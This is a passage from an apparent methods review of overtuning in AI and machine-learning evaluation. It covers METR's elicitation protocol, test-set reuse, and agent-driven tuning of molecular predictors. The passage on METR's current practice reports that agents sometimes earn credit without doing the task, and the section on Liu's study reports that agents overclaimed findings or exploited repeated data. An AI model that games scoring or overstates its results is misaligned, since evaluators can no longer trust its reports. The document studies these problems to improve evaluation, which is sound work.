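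Early stopping is an obvious response to Cawley and Talbot's rising error curve. Makarova and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule for Bayesian optimisation that ends the run when the largest plausible remaining improvement is smaller than the noise in the best setting's score. When Schneider and colleagues added this rule to HEBO, the odds of overtuning fell by about 42%, but the final setting did worse on test data than without the rule nearly as often as it did better. The rule does save computing time, but in most runs it made little difference to the result, and some runs stopped before they had found a good setting.

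Another idea is to hold back part of the tuning data and use it only to choose among the best candidates. Lévesque found that this made the results worse because it left less data for tuning. Westphal and Brannath propose letting several candidates into the final test, which takes no examples away from tuning.

Lévesque got better results by choosing the setting that the Bayesian program's statistical model predicted to be best, rather than the one with the best single score. The prediction uses the scores of similar settings, which averages out some of the luck. In 1997, Andrew Ng suggested picking a setting somewhat below the top of the ranking when the scores are noisy. According to Schneider and colleagues, this works on noisy data but is too cautious otherwise.

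Schröder (2024), in the master's thesis that preceded the paper and has the same title, tried limiting the information available to the tuning program. The method is adapted from Dwork and colleagues' program, which adds noise to holdout scores. Bayesian optimisation used only the protected scores during the search, and the final choice used the real ones. This reduced the gap by 12% on average, but the chosen settings did 0.3% worse on test data. The noise that keeps a program from fitting the tuning subset also makes good settings harder to find, so the method is a poor choice when the final test uses separate data anyway.

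### The effect on the final test

Overtuning shrinks the true difference that the final test has to detect. In the worked example with 800 final questions, a model 4 points better than the baseline had a 72% chance of a significant result. Suppose that the untuned model is level with the baseline and that the best choice during tuning is 4 points better. Relative overtuning then takes away a share of those 4 points:

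| Relative overtuning | Remaining gain | Power with 800 final questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 72% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 points | 62% |
| 0.25 | 3.0 points | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 24% |

At a relative overtuning of 1, there is no improvement left to detect. If losses were as common as in the reanalysed runs, with those between 0.1 and 1 spread evenly, the average power would be about 55%. This estimate is probably too low for a gain of 4 points, since large gains stand out more clearly in the tuning scores. It also leaves out cases where tuning tried a better setting but never ranked it first. Those cases are part of test regret, and with few tuning questions they can be the larger loss.

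Poor tuning can also weaken the baseline. If a researcher tunes a new model carefully but tunes the baseline on too little data, a significant win for the new model is correct for the two finished models, but the baseline method might have won with a better setting. Cawley and Talbot therefore argued that researchers should treat tuning as part of the method and compare whole procedures.

A non-significant result is just as hard to interpret, because tuning may have picked the wrong setting for a method that really is better.

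## Tuning prompts and agent software: METR's development and test tasks

Someone who evaluates a trained language model makes many choices that change its score. They write the prompt and a parser, the code that picks the answer out of the model's output. If the model will work as an agent, they also choose a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools by carrying out its commands and showing it the results. Together these choices make up the setting.

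### Rewriting a prompt is a tuning round

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a tuning loop for scaffolds in which a strong language model, the builder, writes a scaffold for a weaker one:

1. The builder reads the task materials and a set of validation questions with their answers.
2. It writes a scaffold.
3. The weaker model answers the validation questions inside the scaffold and gets a score.
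4. The builder collects every question that the weaker model got wrong, along with the wrong answer, and revises the scaffold.
5. After the last revision, a person runs the final version on a hidden test set.

Each pass through steps 2 to 4 is a tuning round. Reading ten failed answers and adding a sentence to the prompt is also a tuning round, though researchers usually don't record it.

Developers who read the failures on a test learn much more than they would from a score alone. They can then put hints for particular questions in the prompt, or make the parser handle a quirk that occurs in only one task. The small inflation that the Delft group measured with random settings is therefore weak reassurance for people who rewrite prompts after reading the test questions.

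### METR's 2024 protocol

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, published an example protocol in 2024 for testing whether a model could cause serious harm without human help. AI developers would use the score to decide on precautions, such as delaying a release. The protocol relies on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. In outline, the evaluator does the following:

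1. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold. It should at least be able to reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its working memory.
2. Run the agent on the development tasks, read the failures and group them by cause.
3. Fix the most important causes through more training or better software, and repeat. Stop once no easily fixable failures remain and either every major cause has had attention, or the top five have and new ones keep appearing.
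4. Run the agent on the test tasks.
5. Read every test run that fell short of full marks. Repair some kinds of failure and leave the others.
6. Combine the results into one score.

METR suggested using its public tasks for development and its private ones for the final test. It also expected evaluators to write extra tasks to tune on, so that the development tasks could show whether an improvement carried over to tasks not used for tuning. In the accompanying guidelines, METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

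### Repairing failures during the final test

Step 5 depends on three categories of failure. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, a bug may cut off the task instructions, or the agent may submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are failures whose fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

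Evaluators repair every spurious failure, even one that first appears on a test task. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone. They can repair tradeoffs during the test or work on them beforehand with the development tasks.

The rule exists because a thief or a determined user could easily fix a spurious failure, so such a failure is weak evidence of what the model could do in their hands. But an evaluator who follows the rule changes the agent after reading its test results, which is a round of tuning on the test tasks. METR acknowledged that the score will be too high if evaluators wrongly classify failures as spurious.

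A repair that does nothing can still raise the score if the evaluator reruns only failed tasks. Suppose an agent solves each of 50 tasks half the time, and in one run it fails 25. The evaluator wrongly calls ten of the failures spurious and reruns those tasks with the useless repair. About five succeed on the second try, so the score rises from 50% to about 60%. Counting all ten as successes would raise it to 70%. Rerunning every task with the repaired software, including those the agent had already solved, keeps the expected score at 50%. A repair that suits only these tasks can still raise the score, and exposing that effect would take new tasks.

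METR's safeguards are mostly meant to prevent the opposite error, a score that is too low. It recommends that an outside reviewer check the runs that count as failures, and it warns evaluators not to use their discretion over reruns to lower the score. This makes sense if a developer might want its model to look harmless. In a comparison of two models, reviewing failures this way would favour the model whose failures the evaluator read more carefully.

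### How evaluators work now

METR's main measure today is the time horizon, the length of task an agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated through the first half of 2026, staff still choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

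The biggest change is that corrections now routinely lower scores as well as raise them. Agents sometimes earn credit without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to check all runs for this, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the scores. In 2024, METR was wary of lowering scores because a developer could use such corrections to dismiss real successes.

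METR also revises the test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It also updated 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to reward-hack. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because the choice of tasks can change a result this much, it is safest to compare models that ran on the same version of the task set.

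METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It compared two of them, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. The comparison used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was significant.

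During this check, the researcher found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained newlines or spaces, and re-scored those runs. The check covered tasks on which the companies' scaffolds had done much worse than METR's, so any bias from the corrections should have favoured the companies' scaffolds. They still didn't outperform METR's, which strengthens the finding.

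Government institutes have made the separation of data an explicit rule. NAAIMES is a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop methods for testing AI. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to tune prompts on data distinct from the data behind the reported score, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends a three-way split:

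| Part | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 2–5 items | Trying things by hand |
| Tuning set | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts and other settings |
| Evaluation set | 20–30% of items | The final score only |

This is roughly the reverse of METR's split, which has a small development set and a large test set. If the researcher in the worked example kept 250 of the 1,000 questions for the final test, a true 4-point gain would reach significance only 29% of the time, even if tuning had found it. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large set of items doesn't need such a large share for tuning. It covers question-and-answer tests and leaves agent evaluations to other documents, although it says many of the same practices apply to them.

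### Too little tuning or too much

An evaluator who tunes too little may report a result far below what the model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two-thirds of respondents thought limitations of the scaffold might explain a failed run, although the researchers had refined the scaffold several times.

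Tuning on the test tasks causes the opposite error, a score higher than the model would earn on new tasks of the same kind.

Understating a model's dangerous ability is usually a worse mistake than overstating it. A developer could release a model that others then make dangerous with better prompts and tools, and nobody can recall model weights once they are public. Overstating the ability might delay a safe model, but METR suggested that an alarming result should often lead first to a pause and a more careful evaluation, which limits the harm from a false alarm. When a company claims that its new model beats a rival, overstating is the worse mistake because an inflated score would mislead its customers.

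Even so, the danger of underestimating doesn't justify tuning on the test tasks. The evaluator can tune as much as they like on the development tasks without biasing the final score. If they worry that others will later do better, they can add a safety margin, as METR's protocol provides for. Readers can judge and dispute a stated margin, whereas nobody knows the size of the bias from tuning on the test tasks.

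Heavy tuning on the development tasks can also make an agent worse on the test tasks, as with the overtuned models in the previous section. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign. It also suggests testing an agent that is less fitted to the development tasks, to check directly whether the extra tuning made the agent worse.

### Sets of a few dozen tasks

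Tasks that take a skilled person a day or more are expensive to write, so evaluators have few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* would take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Suppose that on 30% of such tasks, a new agent would succeed and the old one would fail, and that the new agent would never fail a task the old one solves. The improvement is significant at the 0.05 level only if the new agent solves at least six tasks that the old one fails. The chance of this is 94% with all 31 tasks, but 28% if the researcher tunes on 16 and tests on the other 15.

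Running each task more times helps only a little, because repeating a task whose result never changes adds no information about how the agent would do on other tasks. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

It is therefore better to tune on other, cheaper tasks and keep all the scarce ones for the final test. METR did something similar when it measured how much its scaffolding had improved its agents, using a mixture of new tasks that it had not used to make the improvements. However, a scaffold that suits short tasks may not suit long ones.

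Critics have also objected that METR's published estimates rely on too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argued that with only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. A reply from METR's side to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a problem. It added that the wide intervals come largely from uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models are generally still significant. That is plausible because the models are tested on the same tasks, so much of the uncertainty cancels when they are compared. It doesn't cancel in the estimate for a single model, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

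### Tasks that come in families

Many agent tasks are variants of one another and may share files, tools or the same underlying trick. HCAST, a collection from which METR draws many of its tasks, has 69 families of such variants. If a researcher splits the tasks at random, some members of a family will be in the development set and others in the test set. Prompt advice that suits one variant will then also help on the others in the test set, and the score will overstate how well the agent would do on unfamiliar problems. Each family therefore has to go entirely into one set.

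Families also reduce the amount of evidence in the final test. If a set has $n$ tasks in families of size $m$, and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the set is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. Sixty tasks in 12 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 20. If the researcher tunes on six families and tests on the other six, and counts each family as a single win or loss, one model must win all six for a significant result.

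In its protocol, METR suggested weighting each task family by the logarithm of its number of tasks, so that large families couldn't dominate the score. METR now computes confidence intervals by resampling families, then tasks, then runs. Treating every task as independent would make the intervals too narrow and produce too many false positives.

### Correcting the winner's curse in prompt searches

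A program that searches for good prompts usually ends with several promising candidates, and someone still has to choose among them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied how to report a score after this final choice. They distinguish the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance to expect if someone reran the whole tuning procedure and used its output on new questions. For a tuning budget $B$, they define the second quantity as

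$$\theta(B)=E\left[\mu\left(W_{\text{new}},\hat a(B;D)\right)\right]$$

where $D$ is the tuning data, $\hat a$ is the prompt or program that the tuning returns, $W_{\text{new}}$ is a new question and $\mu$ is the expected score on it.

Their method, SIREN, estimates a narrower quantity that takes the search and its shortlist as given. It needs evaluation questions that the search never used. In the main experiments it worked as follows:

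1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates.
2. Split the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight. Candidate $k$ with score $s_k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{s_k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best.
4. Score the candidates on the second half and take the weighted average.
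5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

A form of bootstrap then gives confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the choice and the scores. Zhang and colleagues weight the candidates instead of picking a single winner because the winner can change abruptly from one split to the next. In a simulation with two nearly equal candidates, intervals based on picking the winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals based on weights contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

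Another simulation shows how unequal tuning creates false winners. Two systems had the same true accuracy of about 59.6%, and so did every setting of each. System B tried three settings, and system A tried between three and 50. Zhang and colleagues took each system's best score on the same 500 questions:

| Settings tried by A | Average inflation of A's score | A scores higher than B |
|---|---|---|
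| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94.0% |

SIREN's estimates were off by at most 0.3 points in these cases, and it never declared a false winner. The lack of false winners is less impressive because SIREN declared a winner only when two 95% intervals did not overlap, while the other rule accepted any lead.

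They then tested SIREN on real models by tuning prompts for 11 open-weight language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With two search methods and four budgets, this made 176 combinations. The winning prompt's score on the evaluation questions exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

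Most of that difference comes from how the reference value is defined, not from luck. SIREN's own weighting rule sets the reference, and with $\tau=1$ the weights are nearly equal. A candidate that scores 40% gets a weight of 0.525, against 0.475 for one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average performance of the shortlist, and the best candidate should exceed it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with new-data performance calculated under that method's own rule, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

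In these experiments, picking the best of a shortlist on the evaluation questions did little harm. The simulation better illustrates the risk of long searches among equally good settings. Neither result applies to someone who reads the evaluation questions and rewrites the prompt, because SIREN's guarantees begin only after the search has ended, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work.

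## An AI agent that tuned drug-property predictors, scored once on unseen data

Zhang and colleagues could correct the score of a finished shortlist of prompts, but not the effects of an open-ended search. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such a search in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*. They let AI agents rewrite a machine-learning system for up to 100 rounds, guided by scores on a tuning subset, and then measured how much of the improvement remained on unseen data.

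The system predicts drug-related properties of molecules, such as whether a compound damages the liver or how quickly the body clears it. Of the 36 prediction tasks, 22 came from the Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), whose leaderboards Koleiev and colleagues audited, 10 from an older collection called MoleculeNet, and 4 from the drug company Biogen. The agents started from a system modelled on MapLight, which had ranked in the top three on 17 of the TDC leaderboards, so few easy improvements remained.

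### The search and the final check

Ning and colleagues ran three separate searches on each collection. In one, the agents could change only the features (the numbers that describe each molecule), in another only the model code, and in the third only the training data, by finding published measurements to add. Before every round, the software restored all the files the agents weren't allowed to change, so any gain had to come from one kind of change.

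A tuning round went as follows:

1. An agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the record of earlier rounds.
2. It proposes a change and edits the files.
3. The evaluation software trains the system on every task in the collection and scores it on the tuning subset.
4. The software adds the scores to the record, which the next agent reads.

Each search had about 100 rounds on TDC and a target of 30 on the other two collections. For each task, the gain is $(s-b)/|b|$, where $s$ is the new score and $b$ is the baseline's score, with the sign reversed when the score measures error. A gain of 0.01 is therefore a 1% improvement relative to the baseline, not one percentage point.

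After each search, the researchers took the version with the highest average gain on the tuning subset, froze it, retrained it and scored it once on molecules whose labels no agent had seen. They also picked, for each task, the kind of change with the highest tuning gain, or kept the baseline if no gain exceeded 0.005. Each cell in the table gives the average gain on the tuning subset, then on the unseen data:

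| Kind of change | TDC (22 tasks) | MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | Biogen (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.020 → 0.010 | 0.028 → −0.014 |
| Model code | 0.041 → 0.003 | 0.018 → 0.023 | 0.066 → 0.042 |
| Training data | 0.032 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.022 → −0.019 |
| Best kind per task | 0.054 → 0.013 | 0.027 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.042 |

The bottom row shows the main result. The gains from choosing per task stayed positive on all three collections, but on TDC the gain on unseen data was 0.013, about a quarter of the 0.054 the researchers would have reported without that data.

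The evidence that the agents improved the system is also weaker than the three positive averages suggest. The chosen versions beat the baseline on 21 tasks, lost on 12 and tied on 3, and a two-sided sign test on those wins and losses gives a p-value of about 0.16. On TDC, more than half of the average gain comes from one task, predicting which compounds the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down. The score on that task rose from 0.373 to about 0.437, while the average gain on the other 21 TDC tasks was only 0.006.

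The strongest result is on the Biogen data, where all four tasks improved. Ning and colleagues also ran FLAML, a standard tuning program, with the same kinds of model and the same number of rounds. FLAML gained 0.006 on the unseen data, while the agents gained 0.042. One likely reason is that the agents' code averaged the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points, while FLAML returned the single setting that scored best on a small tuning subset.

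### Chance in selection

The model-code gain on TDC fell from 0.041 to 0.003, which Ning and colleagues attribute to chance in selection. The agents kept the best of 100 versions on small tuning subsets, and the winner's score was probably due partly to luck.

Their results for single tasks support this explanation. Model code was the best kind of change, by tuning score, on 13 of the TDC tasks. Sorting those tasks by size gives two very different groups:

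| Training molecules | Tasks | Average tuning gain | Average gain on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,300 | 6 | 0.078 | −0.038 |
| More than 1,700 | 7 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The tuning subsets were about a quarter the size of the training sets, so the small tasks had roughly 100 to 310 tuning molecules and the large ones 450 to 2,100. Results on all six small tasks were worse than the baseline. On one of them, predicting how well a compound passes through a layer of intestinal cells, the error fell by 13% on the tuning subset but rose by 9% on the unseen molecules. Only one of the seven large tasks got worse, by 0.003. This is the pattern to expect from chance, and it agrees with what Schneider and colleagues found about small data sets.

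Chance may not be the whole explanation, however. The researchers also scored seven versions that the agents had saved during the search on the unseen data. From the first version to the last, the tuning gain rose from 0.021 to 0.035 and the gain on unseen data rose from −0.014 to 0.002, so the gap between them barely changed, from 0.035 to 0.033. If luck had built up as the agents tried more versions, the gap should have widened. Most of the luck may have entered in the first few rounds, or the tuning molecules may have differed from the unseen ones in a way that favoured the agents' changes from the beginning.

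### A difference between data sources

The search for extra training data could also fail because outside measurements may come from laboratories that used different methods or studied different compounds. The data may also include the test molecules, so the evaluation software checked every file that the agents proposed. It rejected a file if more than 5% of a task's test molecules appeared in it, and otherwise removed exact matches and close relatives of test molecules. It rejected three proposed databases, which had overlaps of 64% to 89%.

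Eighteen sources passed, and some helped. A small table of drug interactions from the US Food and Drug Administration produced the large CYP2C9 gain of 0.225 on the tuning subset and 0.172 on the unseen molecules. On the Biogen tasks, the outside data raised the tuning score by 0.022 but lowered the final score by 0.019. Ning and colleagues think this happened because the added measurements came from assays (laboratory tests) that did not match Biogen's.

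That is plausible but hard to confirm from these numbers. The feature search on the same four tasks used no outside data, yet it fell almost exactly as far, from 0.028 to −0.014. A mismatch with Biogen's assays should also have lowered the tuning score, since the tuning molecules came from Biogen too. If the added data helped on one part of Biogen's collection and hurt on another, either the result was luck or the two parts contained different kinds of molecules. The parts did differ in this way, because the researchers had split the collection by chemical structure instead of at random.

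### What a random split assures

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), researchers who collected new test questions for a reading benchmark used a formula from Recht and colleagues that separates the two problems. Suppose a model has error $L_S$ on a tuning subset $S$ from a source $D$, and error $L_{S'}$ on a final set $S'$ from a source $D'$. If $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors it would have on unlimited data from each source, then

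$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

The first term contains the selection bias, because the researcher chose the model for its low error on $S$. The second is the difference between the sources. The third is sampling noise in the final set, which averages to zero because the model does not depend on that set.

A random split makes $D$ and $D'$ the same, so the second term is zero for every model, however the researcher found it. The remaining gap comes from chance and shrinks with more examples. A setting that is truly better on the tuning source is also better on the final source. Without a random split, this can fail even with unlimited tuning examples, because the best setting for one kind of data may not be the best for the other. This is why researchers normally draw the tuning subset at random.

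The assurance covers only data similar to what the researcher split. The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that the assumption of independent examples from one unchanging source rarely holds. If a data set contains several samples from each patient, for example, a random split puts samples from the same patient on both sides of the split, and a model can score well by learning patient-specific features.

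### Splitting by chemical structure

Molecular data has the same problem. Chemists often make dozens of slight variations on one compound, and a random split scatters them across the training, tuning and final data. *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (Practical Cheminformatics, 2024) warns that the score is then too optimistic, because the model gets credit for memorizing close relatives of the final molecules.

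A scaffold split avoids this. Software reduces each molecule to its scaffold, roughly its core of rings and the chains that link them, and keeps all molecules with the same scaffold in one set, like a family of agent tasks. scikit-fingerprints' *Dataset splits* recommends a random split if future molecules will resemble the existing ones, and a scaffold split if they will be substantially different, as they often are in drug development.

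Ning and colleagues used scaffold splits for every tuning subset and for the final sets of TDC and Biogen. Some of the MoleculeNet final sets were random. Where the final set contains new scaffolds, the tuning subset should too, because a random one would reward settings that recognise close relatives of the training molecules well. However, the tuning and final molecules then no longer come from the same source in the formula's sense, so a change can suit the scaffolds in one set but not those in the other. Each search used a single tuning split. Averaging over several scaffold-based splits would have made the agents less dependent on one group of scaffolds, but it would have required more training in every round.

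Grouping also reduces independent evidence. Rapolai, Makgai and Arashi (2026), in *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability*, predicted which of 2,039 molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. The molecules had 1,102 scaffolds. When they switched from a random to a scaffold split, their best model's ROC AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.959 and its 95% interval became 2.4 times as wide. They attribute the wider interval to the smaller number of independent groups. But part of the widening must have another cause, because they computed the random-split interval with one fixed test set and the scaffold interval with 200 different ones.

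Scaffold splits do not always separate molecules well. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, measured the similarity between training and test molecules in eight MoleculeNet data sets. In three of them, neither scaffold splits nor splits based on clusters of similar molecules were consistently harder than random ones. A trivial change to a molecule can give it a different scaffold, so similar molecules can still end up in both the training and test sets. Very strict splits, by contrast, make a model look worse than it will be in practice, according to *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), and the most realistic estimates come from training on older measurements and testing on newer ones.

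### Thirty-four methods tuned on six models

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between tuning and final scores. The paper studies AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing one model on a long benchmark can cost about $4,000, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the full benchmark.

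In a side experiment, the researchers asked a coding agent to find a good way to choose the tasks. The agent had six models' results on 107 tasks, and it could change how a method picked 32 of the tasks and how it predicted the full score from them. The evaluation left out each model in turn, fitted the method to the other five and measured the error in predicting the omitted model's full score. The agent saw this error and tried again. The researchers withheld a seventh model's results from the agent.

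As the agent tried 34 candidate methods, its tuning error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but its error on the seventh model, which it had not tuned on, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Leaving out one model at a time gave no protection, because the agent used the same six errors to guide every revision. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so a long search can easily find a method that happens to fit six models. The final check used only one model, so the 4-point error is a rough estimate of how the methods would do on other new models, but it was enough to show that the tuning error of 0.01 was worthless as an estimate.

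Aggarwal and colleagues used a different method to choose the task sets they released, and a single error estimate can be too optimistic there too. A set of 50 tasks from another benchmark had an average error of 2.16 points on left-out models, while sets of 49 and 51 tasks chosen in the same way had errors of 4.36 and 4.21 points.

### Agents that judge their own forecasts

With real molecules or models, researchers can only estimate whether an improvement is genuine. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) used simulated market returns, where the true relationship is known. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight series that might predict them, of which at most one did. It could try many forecasting models before submitting one and stating whether that model would forecast returns over the next 360 months better than their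 past average.

In 110 data sets with no real predictor, the four agents claimed success 16% to 44% of the time. A conventional regression test with a Holm correction gave false positives in 8% of the same data sets. Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. Their false positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but they also missed more real effects. When the real predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns, Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%.

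Liu also tried letting a fixed test decide. The agent submits its forecasting model, and a one-sided significance test compares the model's forecasts with the historical average on the 360 months that the agent never saw. This test gave at most 5% false positives, however many models the agent had tried, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the real effects of the same size. Under the 5% instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 detected more than this, and the other two agents detected less, at 6% and 15%. A researcher could not have known in advance which agents would be too cautious, whereas the fixed test gave similar results for all three. Its detection rate was low because the final set was small and the effect was very weak, so the low rate does not mean that the agents had found nothing.

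The fixed test also needs withheld months that are independent of the earlier ones. In some of his simulations, Liu built the returns by resampling a limited pool of real market data, so the same sequences of returns appeared in both periods. Some agents submitted models that detected a repeated sequence and predicted the returns that had followed it before. Those models also worked in the withheld period, so they would have passed a significance test there. Liu therefore used returns with freshly generated random shocks for his main estimates of the agents' error rates.

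## A 200-round improvement loop that reuses its evaluation set

Liu's fixed test came once, after the agent had finished searching. Some AI systems now improve in a loop with no such end point. In each round, a language model proposes changes to the system, and a program scores them and accepts or rejects each one. Accepted changes become part of the system for the next round. Using 2,000 fresh labelled examples per round would take 400,000 over 200 rounds, so most loops score every round on the same set.

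Reusing a small evaluation set can quickly lead to overfitting. In an experiment in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a language model answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires evidence from several paragraphs. A loop revised the rules for choosing paragraphs and the model's memory of earlier questions. It proposed and judged changes using the same 20 questions, and kept any change that raised the score. Averaged over five runs, the gain on those 20 questions reached 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round and fell to −2.2 by round ten.

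*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method for using one evaluation set throughout a run. It guarantees, with 95% probability, that every change it accepts is a real improvement.

### Three sources of false wins

Sun and colleagues call an accepted change a promotion. A promotion is false if the new system is no better than the one it replaces. In their experiment a loop runs for 200 rounds with up to eight candidates in each, and false promotions can arise in three ways:

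- **Selection within a round.** The best of eight noisy scores is probably too high.
- **Repeated testing.** Two hundred rounds give chance many opportunities. If all 1,600 candidates were useless, tests at the 0.05 level would still produce about 80 false positives.
- **Adaptive dependence.** The language model proposes new candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored on the same examples.

Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round had fresh examples. A Bonferroni correction handles both by dividing the threshold by the total number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. But the correction assumes that each useless candidate has at most a 0.00003 chance of passing, which is true only if the evaluation examples had no influence on the candidate.

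An invented example shows how adaptive dependence breaks this assumption. Suppose the evaluation set has 10,000 questions and the language model proposes a series of useless tweaks to a prompt. Each tweak changes the result on 100 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a win or a loss. About 3% of such tweaks win 60 or more of their 100 questions by luck, so some 320 tweaks would include about nine of them. A 60 to 40 split is only two standard deviations from even, and the Bonferroni threshold requires four, so the loop rejects all nine.

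But the model is given the scores of the nine tweaks, and it proposes a candidate that combines them. If the tweaks affect different questions, the combination wins about 540 of 900 disagreements. Its lead of 180 is six standard deviations, so it passes the test easily even though it is no better than the original prompt. The loop has run about 320 tests, far fewer than the 1,600 the correction allowed for. The correction failed because the winning candidate combined tweaks that had scored well by chance on this evaluation set.

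### How REUSE works

REUSE limits what the proposer, here a language model, can learn from the evaluation set. A run goes as follows:

1. Before the run, set aside an evaluation set that plays no part in development.
2. In each round, the proposer generates $K$ candidates. It may use the tuning examples freely.
3. Compare each candidate with the current system on the evaluation set, using the exact one-sided sign test.
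4. If any candidate has a p-value below the threshold for that round, accept the one with the largest gain. Otherwise keep the current system.
5. Tell the proposer which candidate won, if any, and nothing else.

The proposer still adapts to the evaluation set, but only through this list of decisions, and the possible lists can be counted. Suppose REUSE has accepted $p$ changes in the first $t-1$ rounds. Those acceptances could have occurred in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ combinations of rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, so there are $N=\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. For any fixed history, the next candidates depend only on the tuning data and the proposer's random choices, so a comparison within that history is an ordinary planned test.

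This is the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues from the discussion of Salzberg's paper, worked out for an improvement loop. REUSE divides the error budget over every comparison in every possible history. A comparison in round $t$ after $p$ acceptances gets

$$\frac{0.05}{K\,N}\times\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\times\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

The factor of $K$ accounts for choosing among the current round's candidates. The middle fraction is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and the sum of these values never exceeds 1, however long the run lasts. The last fraction takes the same values as $p$ rises from zero. The total chance of a false promotion therefore stays below 5%, and nobody has to fix the number of rounds in advance.

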